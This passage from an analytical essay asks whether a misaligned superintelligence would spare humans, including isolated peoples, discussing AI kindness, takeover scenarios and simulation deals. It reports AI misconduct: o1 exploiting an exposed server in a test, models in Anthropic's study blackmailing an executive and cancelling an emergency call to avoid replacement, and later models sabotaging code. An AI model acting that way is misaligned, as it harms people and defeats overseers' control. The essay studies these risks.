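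The AI would have far fewer resources when people needed its help most. A billionth of the world's present energy use is 20 kilowatts, and even after nine doublings it would be only ten megawatts. To protect anyone's climate, the AI would have to commit a lot of resources early, in the expectation of having more later. A patient and well-organised AI would do that easily. An AI that gave each of its aims a fixed share of its current resources would not, and the share for human welfare might become enormous only years after the people it was meant to help had died.

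Small groups would also be the easiest to overlook. A plan to save humanity might start with cities and a list of known settlements, but nobody has a reliable record of where the Mashco Piro are.

### Whether a system could have enough

The AI would also give up less by sparing people if it stopped wanting more. *Can the AI be satisfied* accepts that some desires have a limit. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but will not spend the rest of his life hoarding oxygen. He may still want to be richer, or to make the world better, and there is no obvious amount of either that would satisfy him. An AI with a hundred goals would have a use for every star it could reach if just one of those goals had no limit.

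That argument shows that the AI would want the Earth's resources, but not how much. Suppose 99.9% of what an AI cares about is already as good as it can be, and only the remaining thousandth improves with each extra star. Preserving the Earth would still mean giving up a billionth of the stars, but that loss would be only a trillionth of what the AI cares about. If it gave people's survival a weight of one part in a hundred billion, it would save them. It would let them die if everything it cares about improved with each extra star, because the loss would then be a billionth. An AI that gave their survival no weight would let them die in either case.

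Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will build a contented superintelligence and stop there. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI on increasingly hard problems teaches it to be persistent. His example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, o1 had to break into another computer to find a hidden piece of text, but a fault had stopped that computer from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. He adds that a lazy AI might build a helper that isn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get something done.

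Some programs have become extremely good at a task without taking as much as they could. Readers of *The Sun is big* pointed to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its makers trained it to win, whatever the margin, and near the end of a game it would often give away points and win by half a point. A similar program, KataGo, sometimes passed its turn because it predicted a win either way. Researchers built an opponent that exploited this and beat it on a quirk of the scoring rules. One reader had heard that Go programs trained to win by as much as possible play far more aggressively.

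These examples are evidence against the idea that great ability always brings relentlessness. But a game of Go has a definite end, and once a win is certain, more effort can't make it more certain. An AI trying to protect something for billions of years would never reach that point, and KataGo's defeats show what could happen if it relaxed too early. Commercial pressure could make AIs more relentless or less. The same reader who described KataGo's mistake thought businesses would much rather buy an AI that told them a goal was out of reach than one that broke into a server to reach it.

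An AI's contentment would help the islanders only if it were content with very little. Even if its industry stopped after five doublings, at less than two trillionths of the Sun's output, they would probably lose much of their reef. An AI satisfied with one nuclear power station would stay far below that level, but one that would be satisfied with a single solar system would still have to start from the Earth, where the factories are. If it cared nothing for people, it would have no reason to stop at the fifth doubling instead of the twelfth.

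## Whether the system would care about humans at all

Sparing people might take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually have, but an AI that did not care about them at all would not give up even that. Whether a misaligned AI would spare people therefore depends largely on whether it would care about them even slightly, and on what that concern would lead it to do. Christiano and Soares debated both questions in a long exchange of online comments, and later discussions still tend to start from it.

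### Christiano's argument

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether the weaker agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measures how kind an agent is by the share of its resources it would give to helping them. A kind person cares about the actual cows and tries not to do anything to them that they would find crazy or perverse, whereas someone who merely liked the look of cows might happily replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. Christiano accepts that people kill cows to get something they want, but claims they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

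Christiano reasons from humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, and thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weak agents want. A millionth of the world's yearly output is roughly $110 million, and governments spend far more than that on nature reserves alone. One reader cited factory farming and thought Christiano greatly overstated human kindness. But an AI would need to devote only a thousandth of Christiano's figure to reach a billionth of its resources. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth, and asked why they were so sure it would be a million times less kind than we are.

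He also expects a mind that comes out of a messy process to have many separate motives, which gives it many chances to be a little kind. Suppose, for illustration, that any given motive has one chance in a thousand of being kind. A mind with *N* independent motives then has at least one kind motive with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*

If each of a system's motives independently had a one in a thousand chance of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one was kind would be 0.1% for a single motive, 63% for a thousand and 99% for five thousand. If a thousand motives had equal weight, one kind motive would receive a thousandth of the system's resources, far more than it would need to save everyone. But if training produced all the motives by pushing towards one objective, they might all lack kindness for the same reason, and the chance would fall back towards one in a thousand.

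Christiano thinks selection would hardly act against a trace of kindness once it exists. Humanity's present power use would have to double a little over 110 times to match the output of every star an AI could reach. If an AI gave away a billionth of its growth at each doubling, it would end up less than a ten-millionth smaller than a rival that gave away nothing. One commenter still expected competition between generations of AIs to gradually eliminate such motives. Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep a little kindness and otherwise do whatever it needed to stay competitive, unless competition became so extreme that saving people took a large share of its resources. Another commenter thought the real burden would be having to consider humans in every plan. That burden seems to shrink as an AI's resources grow, from serious with one data centre to very light with a whole star.

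### Reasoning from a single case

Christiano answers the objection that one kind species is very little evidence by arguing that it is still better than the guesses on the other side. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that kindness is rare, arising in one intelligent species in a thousand, and gives a 10% chance that it is common, arising in half of them. Human kindness is 500 times as likely if kindness is common, so after observing it the sceptic should be about 98% sure that kindness is common, and should give the next species a 49% chance of being kind.

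This reasoning would fail if people had picked out kindness only because they happen to have it. For example, it would be a mistake to conclude that AIs would probably like art because humans do, since we would have picked art only after noticing that humans like it. Christiano thinks kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, whatever its own traits, would want to know whether the AI would kill it.

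A better objection is that a superintelligent AI would not be another evolved species. As Christiano summarises Yudkowsky's view, human kindness came from many accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, were not clever enough to track exactly who owed what, lived among allies, understood other people by imagining being them, and adopted religions that told them to be good. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and AIs almost none.

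Christiano thinks the length of Yudkowsky's list counts against his conclusion, because each influence on it seems to encourage kindness by itself. Suppose there are ten such influences, and another kind of mind has an independent, even chance of sharing each one. If any one of them is enough to produce a trace of kindness, the mind has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with none, but if all ten are needed, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with any. Yudkowsky's list does not show which case is closer to the truth. Christiano's reading seems more natural for a trace, since a mind could presumably get a billionth of our kindness without our whole history. He can also point to influences that only AIs have, such as training that rewards them for treating people well. However, an AI might lack most of the human influences at once because it did not grow up in a tribe.

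Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution had little time to act on humans once they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. If kindness made the AI do worse in training, further training would eventually remove it. He doubts that kindness would usually make it do worse, but accepts that enough training on cases where it did would get rid of it.

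### Soares's reply

Soares accepts that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on giving weak agents what they want, in precisely the right way, would leave people with a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI's concern would take that form. It might grant wishes in a way that let all but the most careful people ruin themselves. It might act on what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after long reflection. To satisfy a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He thinks there are very many ways to care about weak agents and that most of them, carried to extremes, do not keep existing people around.

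He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 for every fish to get what it wants, but not if the same $5 could instead give the fish a future in which they rose above their condition and learned the meaning of friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien species would sooner teach it about friendship than grant its wishes or leave it alone. This makes a small share of an AI's resources much less reassuring. An AI could set aside a billionth of them for people, which would be plenty, and then use it all for something close to what people wanted that it liked better.

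Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help someone and find that he hates the help, they try something else. A strict utilitarian might insist on an improvement that its beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask them first. Respecting what someone wants usually includes some respect for his independence. A commenter added that people who disagree about whether pleasure, a natural habitat or being left alone is good for fish could still find an option that they all consider better than killing the fish.

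That is a good answer to the claim that an AI which cared about us in a strange way would kill us. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to preserve existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. But it is a much weaker reason to expect an AI to leave North Sentinel Island alone. Nearly every form of care would give an AI a reason not to let the islanders starve, but several would also give it a reason to provide antibiotics, schools or a better island. The islanders would be in roughly the position of Soares's aliens, who would get lessons in friendship from well-meaning visitors.

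### Replicas

An AI that liked having humans around might be able to make something it liked more. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses survived the arrival of cars because some people enjoy having them. He thinks humans would be safe with an AI that enjoyed them in the same way, as long as it preferred them to the "puppets" it could build from the same material.

Another participant in the exchange thought that an AI's idea of a human would probably drift towards an ideal that existing people fit badly. For an AI that had learned about us from the internet, the ideal human might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. A different commenter compared this to loving one's country. Someone who could rewrite every detail of his country's culture would probably keep the parts he loved but change so much else that his neighbours would not recognise it.

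Even slight care for humanity in general would give an AI a reason to clear North Sentinel Island if it valued human-like minds by their number. The island receives about 60 megawatts of sunlight per islander, assuming a population of 200. If the AI turned a third of that into useful power and could run a human-like mind on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, it could run a million such minds in place of each islander.

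Christiano built care for the particular people who exist into his definition because it protects the islanders from this. The participant who expected the drift doubts that such care would survive careful thought. He suspects that he himself might come to see no reason to favour the people alive when the AI arrived over everyone who could have existed instead. He compared today's idea of kindness to an older concern for sky gods and the spirits that make crops grow, which people dropped because they stopped thinking the idea described anything, not because they became cruel to the gods. Similarly, another commenter imagined three-year-olds debating whether an AI would be kind to their stuffed animals.

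Greenblatt found this implausible as a forecast about people. He thinks most humans, and perhaps most aliens, would still want, on reflection, to preserve existing beings that preferred not to die. Christiano likewise doubts that reflection would lead people to give up 99% of their kindness. The comparison with gods also seems weaker than it first looks, because people stopped caring about sky gods when they concluded that the gods didn't exist, and an AI could hardly conclude that about the Sentinelese. The AI could still decide that "what they want" was too vague to act on.

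### Valuing people, their wishes or their boundaries

Care for a remote community could mean valuing its members, valuing what they want or respecting the boundary around them.

An AI that valued the lives of the Sentinelese would have reason to protect them from anything that might kill them, which on North Sentinel includes infections, storms, childbirth and earthquakes. If it wanted them to live as long as possible, it could hardly leave them in a forest without doctors. They would survive, but their way of life would stay intact only if the AI could protect them without their noticing.

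An AI that valued what the islanders want would do better at first. They drive visitors away, and a superintelligence could learn their language from hidden microphones and confirm that they want to be left alone. But wishes change, and they differ within a community. A mother with a dying child might want help that her neighbours would forbid. The islanders already salvage iron, and if an AI left a fresh supply on the beach whenever they wanted some, they might soon forget how to manage without it. Soares worries that people could agree to every step in a sequence like this and arrive somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

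An AI that respected boundaries would, by default, not intervene. In the simplest version, as one commenter described it, the AI would treat a being and its surroundings as one closed system and let it run. Only things the being could take in without being corrupted would be allowed to cross the boundary. The commenter argued that thinking about preferences always leads towards ways of helping, because a preference maximiser counts every unmet wish as a loss, while thinking about boundaries leads towards offering people acceptable options and not manipulating them.

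Of the three, only respect for boundaries would reliably leave the community intact, and only if the AI drew the boundary widely enough. An AI that stayed off the island could still heat the lagoon and block the Sun, so the boundary would have to include the climate and sunlight. Strict non-intervention would also mean letting the islanders die in an epidemic that the AI could have stopped. An AI that saw the community as a system to keep running might be satisfied with running it on a computer. If it copied the island and everyone on it accurately enough, the copies would not notice the change, but the original people and land would be gone.

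People also disagree about where to draw such lines, as the dispute over controlled contact with the islanders shows. Current AI models appear to lean towards protection. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked language models to choose between conflicting values in settings such as banking, medicine, marketing and streaming. The models consistently put safety above human autonomy, though a little less firmly in marketing and streaming. Their answers correlated very strongly with those of AI practitioners and of a representative sample of Americans, so the models may well have learned this ranking from people. An AI that applied it to North Sentinel would have a reason to land and vaccinate the islanders, although that decision is very different from choosing safety in a bank's software.

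### Kindness learned from human text

Much of the exchange concerned minds in general, but the AIs that companies build begin as large language models, which learn to predict text written by people. Some writers think this changes the odds that an AI would care about humans. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that such a model cannot learn what people know without also absorbing their conventions, expectations and values. When it predicts what a sensible person would write next, it is already choosing among actions that people have selected as good. Developers then train it further to be helpful and harmless. Christiano thinks all this training makes a trace of kindness at least as likely in an AI as our past made it in us.

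However, a model trained on human text learns to imitate cruel people as well as kind ones, and a suitable prompt can bring out either. Even an accurate copy of human kindness would include human ideas about who deserves it. One commenter pointed out that the same species produced Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people went along with each.

Some evidence also suggests that the values models absorb are not typical of people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the value profiles of leading models with those of humans around the world. Two people differ on average by 0.527 on the study's scale. The closed models, whose makers keep them private, differed from the human average by 86.7% more than that, and the open models by 42.7% more. Most of the models clustered near one extreme type of profile outside the natural human range. So they seem to have absorbed an exaggerated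 version of part of our values. Soares would expect this, since he thinks the details of kindness matter. Christiano could answer that even a badly distorted trace of kindness can give an AI some reason not to kill everyone.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to inferring much from an AI's good behaviour. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, because it might act that way for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to give people a share of the future. Soares has argued elsewhere that kindness was useful to our ancestors, for example by making them trustworthy allies, and that an AI could get the same benefits in other ways. People seem to understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so another person's pain can hurt them. An AI might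 understand human pain perfectly using machinery that doesn't connect it to any pain of its own.

He also gives the example of an AI whose kindness might operate only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera, and not for distant people it cannot see. If it later noticed the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone, or decide that the kindness had been a quirk and drop it. Language models learn to be kind mainly in conversations with users, and no Sentinelese has ever used one. If an AI cared only about people who resemble its users, the islanders would be among the first it left out.

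### How current models weigh human lives

Researchers have begun to measure what models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to choose one. The researchers swapped the order of the options, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility to each outcome with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

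P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a lead of one standard deviation gives 84%. If a model answered at random, no set of utilities would predict its choices. The larger the model, the better the utilities did, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples that the team sampled.

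To compare lives, the team asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. By working out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another, they found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

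A curve of this shape would be good for small peoples because it responds to proportions. If an AI valued each people separately and used the same *a* for all of them, losing 190 of 200 Sentinelese would count as much as losing 95% of the population of India. Mazeika and colleagues compared countries, so this assumes their curve also applies to islands.

The results are evidence against complete indifference in today's models, at least in what they say. But a model loses nothing by choosing "A" or "B", so the test cannot show how much it would give up to save anyone. The team found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, which is mildly reassuring, although some capable models did not. Larger models were also more averse to having their values changed, which would help preserve any kindness they had as well as their odd exchange rates.

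*Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested what models do when a person is in their way. In the study, 16 models played an email agent at a fictional firm, each with the goal of serving American interests. Each model received information that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In a more extreme version, he was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The table gives the results for the ten models in the second test, from 100 runs each.

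| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | about 0% |

Anthropic designed both scenarios so that harming the executive looked like the only way to succeed, and it calls the second "extremely contrived". The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

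These figures are alarming for AIs in general, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. A model had to give up its whole assigned goal to save the executive, so one that would sacrifice only a billionth of its resources for human life would have cancelled the call every time. The control condition, in which nobody threatened the model or opposed its goal, is closest to the islanders' situation. No model blackmailed anyone in that condition. In the second test, a low rate of cancelled calls in the control was guaranteed, because Anthropic left out any model that cancelled more than 1% of them. Letting a rescue go ahead also required the model only to do nothing, whereas the islanders might need an AI to reroute its factories.

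Training can quickly change behaviour such as blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a follow-up from May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI gave advice on hard problems instead of facing them itself, produced the same improvement, and the researchers expect its effect to carry over to more situations. Other failures remain, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A superintelligence in control of the world would be about as far from its training as a system could get, and no test can convince a model that it is in that position.

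### Hostility and fixation

Christiano leaves aside AIs that have spite or some other strong preference against human survival. But his argument that a mind with thousands of motives probably has a kind one equally suggests that it may have a cruel one, and killing 200 people would take far less effort than preserving their climate. Any reason to expect the kind motives to outweigh the cruel ones has to come from how AIs learn. They learn from human writing, most of which expresses disapproval of cruelty to harmless strangers, and developers train them against it. The kind motives therefore probably do outweigh the cruel ones, though perhaps not by much in an AI whose training went badly wrong.

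Remote peoples would be safer than most from an AI that came to hate those who had trained, restricted or threatened it, because groups like the Sentinelese have done none of these things. In Anthropic's tests, the models acted against a man who was about to replace them. An AI that hated all humans would hate remote peoples too, and it might keep people alive in order to hurt them.

A fixation on people seems more likely than hatred, because developers train AIs on human reactions. An AI that learned to seek approval might want as many approving humans as possible. It could breed them, build them or alter existing ones, and remote communities would be either useless to it or raw material. One commenter imagined a fixation that would be worse for humans than indifference, in which an AI extracted everyone's momentary mental state and filled the universe with copies, each frozen in a moment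 of bliss.

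## Reasons to keep humans for use or for payment

An AI with no kindness might still keep people alive if they were worth more to it than the land and sunlight they used. They might work for it or know things it wanted to learn. Someone else might also pay it to spare them.

### Labour

Some people who hope to live alongside superintelligent AIs expect to trade with them. Two centuries ago the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

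| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain by trading two buns for each hot dog.

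If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, those ratios would stay the same and the trade would still help both countries. But this doesn't mean that an AI would always find it worthwhile to hire people. Comparative advantage shows only that Sylvania does better by trading than by making its own buns, which doesn't help Sylvania if Freedonia takes its wheat fields.

Yudkowsky points out that the argument from comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. After cars arrived, people sent horses to glue factories because the horses' work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, Europeans did not necessarily gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

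By a rough calculation, a human worker would have to be more useful than 100 AI minds combined to justify the land used to grow the worker's food. A person needs about 100 watts of food, and crops in good conditions turn perhaps 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, so feeding someone takes about ten kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same field could turn a fifth of that into electricity, enough for 100 AI minds if each used as little power as a human brain. Hunters and fishers need far more land, so each of them would have to be more useful than a much larger number of AI minds.

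Having something the AI wants would not be enough to protect people either. Arnault, the billionaire in Yudkowsky's example, would not pay you $77 for an Oreo cookie if he could buy one for less elsewhere, even if he valued it at more than $77. An AI could probably use its own machines to make nearly anything people make, with fewer resources than it would need to trade for it.

The Sentinelese have little to sell except honey, fish and turtle eggs, and they drive traders away. A polar station's mechanics might find work while the AI still lacked robots, and a farming community could feed other workers. Turchin (2021) suggests in *Message to Any Future AI* that humans could do jobs such as sorting rubbish, since their bodies repair themselves, reproduce and do complex computations on little energy. He concedes that nanotechnology could do the sorting more efficiently. Any such job would protect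 workers only while they were useful, and they would probably lose their old way of life.

### Knowledge

An AI might value people more for what it could learn from them. *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to keep humanity, because any model of people leaves something out, as a map leaves out most of a city. The essay relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. For a human life, that program might be about as long as a complete record of that life.

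Some processes also have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table would require accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside it, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every particle in the universe. If human societies are anything like this, even a superintelligence could not predict their future from a model.

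The case for keeping humans as a source of information is stronger for isolated peoples than for anyone else. An AI trained on the internet would start with the writings of billions of people and almost nothing from North Sentinel. It would not know the islanders' language, stories or names for plants, or what they have learned about living off one forest and one lagoon. It could also learn from them which human habits develop with hardly any outside influence.

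An AI that wanted to study an uncontacted people such as the Sentinelese would have a reason to keep everyone off their island, including its own visible machines, because observing them openly would spoil the information it was collecting. Of all the uses an AI might have for the Sentinelese, study comes closest to leaving them intact.

But the AI might not need to study the islanders for long. Suppose it hid cameras on the island and recorded all 200 people continuously, at ten megabits per second each. A year of recordings would fit on about 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The AI could probably learn the language in that time, and after ten or twenty years it would have seen most of what the islanders do. If it then scanned their brains, it could run copies of them as often as it liked, adding a drought or a shipwreck to see what happened. Doing this on the real island would ruin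 it for further study.

One commenter on the essay argued that an AI would need real humans to check its simulations against, but could do without them once the simulations were accurate. The essayist doubted that anyone could simulate humanity perfectly without real humans. That is probably true, but few purposes require a perfect simulation. For example, an AI studying how people share food would not need to predict who will catch a fish on a given day.

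Another commenter objected that, by the same argument, an AI bent on learning should turn people into computers, because the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them. The author answered that the AI would prefer to study more complex things. The commenter replied that an AI could make better objects of study than any it found, because nobody designed people or rocks to be as interesting as possible. This seems right. General curiosity gives an AI no reason to prefer the islanders to whatever it could build on their island, so curiosity would protect them only if the AI were curious about humans in particular.

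### Appeals written for machines

Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, wrote his message assuming that any AI trying to improve itself will read what people have written about AI. He addresses it mainly to a "young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He submitted a version for an AI alignment prize in 2017 and has revised it since.

In part of the message, he explains why cooperating with people would serve almost any goal. Elsewhere he suggests that the AI may be in a simulation that tests its behaviour. He also offers it deals with distant minds and sets it philosophical puzzles that he hopes might halt it. The table gives the main practical uses he lists for humans, with an estimate of the least that an AI would have to keep if it had no other reason to spare anyone.

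| Use for humans in Turchin's list | The least the AI would have to keep |
|---|---|
| Simulating human history, to estimate what kinds of aliens exist | Records, and perhaps some people to check the simulations against |
| Work in factories or sorting rubbish | Enough workers, near the work |
| Brains as computers, or uploads as parts of the AI | Living brains or copies |
| The unique information in each person | A recording or brain scan |
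| Goods to trade with aliens or a benevolent AI | Recordings, or a small living sample |
| Uses that nobody has thought of yet | Stored scans, or a small living population |

Turchin does not claim that any of these uses is worth much. He compares them with the little that the AI would gain by killing people:

value of keeping humans = approval of any simulators + other uses + obligations under deals − danger from humans − value of their atoms and habitat

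He argues that the total will stay positive, partly because killing people, unlike sparing them, is irreversible. The AI also needs their atoms less as it spreads through space. He estimates that a habitat in space would take at least ten tonnes of material per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone, which is one 60-billionth of the Earth's mass.

The same figures show why Turchin's argument gives the islanders little protection where they are. A small group would need a base of only a few thousand tonnes, and he thinks the information about humanity would fit into a few milligrams of computing material. He recommends that the AI keep the Earth as well, but says this would take the most resources of any way to preserve people. An AI that wanted only to keep its options open would probably store just the information. He also asks an AI that must kill people to do so reversibly, by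 freezing or scanning their brains.

Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar appeal in an open letter to advanced AIs, which updates one that four other writers published in 2023. He argues that reviving humanity and its ecosystem later might take more effort than preserving them, and that the revived people would be less inclined to trust the AI. A rejoinder to the 2023 letter borrows its title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, and accepts that some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but not nearly as many as there are now.

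If an AI kept only a sample of humanity, it might keep a larger share of remote peoples than of everyone else. An AI that could preserve a hundred communities would probably want them to be as different as possible. The Sentinelese would then be an obvious choice, and they already feed themselves. A polar station's crew would add little variety, since its members' languages, training and habits all exist elsewhere.

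People in such a collection might not have good lives. One reader of the original *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* feared that such appeals reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of suffering, because nothing in them encourages an AI to maintain lives worth living. Paul Shepherd, the founder of We Build Bots, says in proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* that if an AI came to rule us and thought its own machines better workers, our best hope would be that it kept us as "some kind of pet".

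Turchin estimates that his message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. The physicist Stephen Holler told proto.life that an AI would presumably want to keep growing regardless of the arguments. A superintelligence would also know that Turchin wants to live, and it could work out for itself whether people are useful.

### Selling people to aliens

Soares takes alien buyers more seriously than the other uses. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024), he says that oblivion is the most likely result of a takeover. But he thinks that if anything of us survived, the most likely reason would be that the AI had kept copies of our minds and sold them to aliens. He expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant, because the aliens might want us out of kindness or might want to alter us to suit their tastes.

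Greenblatt noted in the same discussion that an AI can copy uploads using almost no resources, so buyers need not outbid each other. One civilisation could buy copies of the islanders and give them a forest to live in, while another could buy a second set of copies to use in a ritual. Neither sale would require the AI to preserve the island or anyone living on it.

An AI that wanted to offer alien buyers people from the twenty-first century would also do better to store recordings of them than to keep a community alive, because the wait for a buyer would be so long. Matolcsi thinks the nearest aliens spreading through space are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since they would otherwise have conquered Earth already. Even if they and the AI approached each other at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. By then a living community would have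 gone through roughly two million generations, and its members might no longer be recognisably human.

An AI that wanted aliens to trust it would have more reason to keep people alive. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens might judge the AI by how it had treated humans, and that they might be able to tell survivors from people it had recreated. If so, the AI could not repair its reputation later by reviving everyone from scans. It might still forge the evidence, or keep one well-treated population to show visitors. Aliens who cared nothing for weaker beings might not mind what had happened to humans.

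### Payment from civilisations that succeeded

An AI might also spare humans in return for a reward from people much like us. A human civilisation somewhere might build a superintelligence that shared its values, and go on to control a large part of the universe. That civilisation could reward AIs that spared the people in worlds where the AI did not share human values, even if it could never contact those worlds. This would be acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

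An early version was closer to a threat. As Turchin recounts, Rolf Nelson promised in 2007 that if humans built a friendly AI, it would copy rogue AIs into simulations and switch off any that destroyed humanity there. A real rogue AI could not rule out being one of the copies, so it might spare humanity. Bostrom later described a similar idea, which he called anthropic capture.

Matolcsi replaced the threat with a payment. In his proposal, the successful civilisation simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI and watches what any misaligned AI does after taking over. To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that does this receives ten planets in the real universe,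 provided it does not torture anyone there. An AI that harms people receives at most a server to run on.

The AI has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to discover whether its world is real, and trying to find out breaks the rules. A real AI would face the same choice, because it could not tell that its world was real. After colonising many stars, it might well conclude that nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it would already have bound itself not to harm people.

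Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and gives a probability *p* to being in one of these simulations. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets in a simulation and loses one in the real world:

expected gain = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

The AI breaks even by sparing us when *p* is one in eleven, or about 9%. At 50%, it would expect to gain four and a half planets.

Enough simulations could raise *p* above 9% even if success were rare. If a fraction *q* of civilisations succeed, each success runs *N* simulations, and each failure contains one real AI takeover, then

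*p* = *qN* / (*qN* + 1 − *q*)

With a success rate of 1%, ten simulations for each success would make *p* about 9.2%, just enough. A thousand would make it 91%.

This still does not settle whether the AI would leave people on their land. Matolcsi says he would also give two planets to an AI that killed everyone physically but ran their uploads, if the uploads had experiences like the originals'. Uploading everyone would take almost none of a planet's resources, so an AI that doubted it was in a simulation would do better to upload people than to leave them where they live.

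| Chance of being in a simulation | Expected gain from sparing the Earth | Expected gain from uploading everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 planets | 0.02 planets |
| 5% | −0.45 planets | 0.10 planets |
| 10% | 0.10 planets | 0.20 planets |
| 20% | 1.20 planets | 0.40 planets |
| 50% | 4.50 planets | 1.00 planets |

On these terms the AI would spare the Earth only if *p* were above one in nine. Below that, it would scan the Sentinelese along with everyone else. Simulators could lower this threshold by paying less for uploads, but AIs that were unlikely to spare the Earth might then save nobody.

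Ten planets would also be far too little if sparing people slowed the AI down, since it would lose about three galaxies in a year's delay. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, allowing for aliens taking some of the territory in the meantime. He thinks enough people alive today care about their families' survival to provide roughly a ten-millionth of a successful civilisation's resources.

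Running more simulations would not stretch that budget. The more AIs share it, the less each of them gets. For an AI that cares about its total resources across all these worlds, *N* cancels out. If *T* is the share of its universe that each successful civilisation pays and *C* is the share each real AI loses, the trade is worthwhile when

*qT* > (1 − *q*)*C*

If *T* is a ten-millionth and *C* is a hundred-millionth, civilisations would again have to succeed at least one time in eleven. Soares pointed out that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideally rational AI, but would still run the simulations. He thinks the first AI to take over might respond to the thought that it was probably in a simulation, but ignore a deal with worlds it could never affect.

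### Whether anyone could pay, and would

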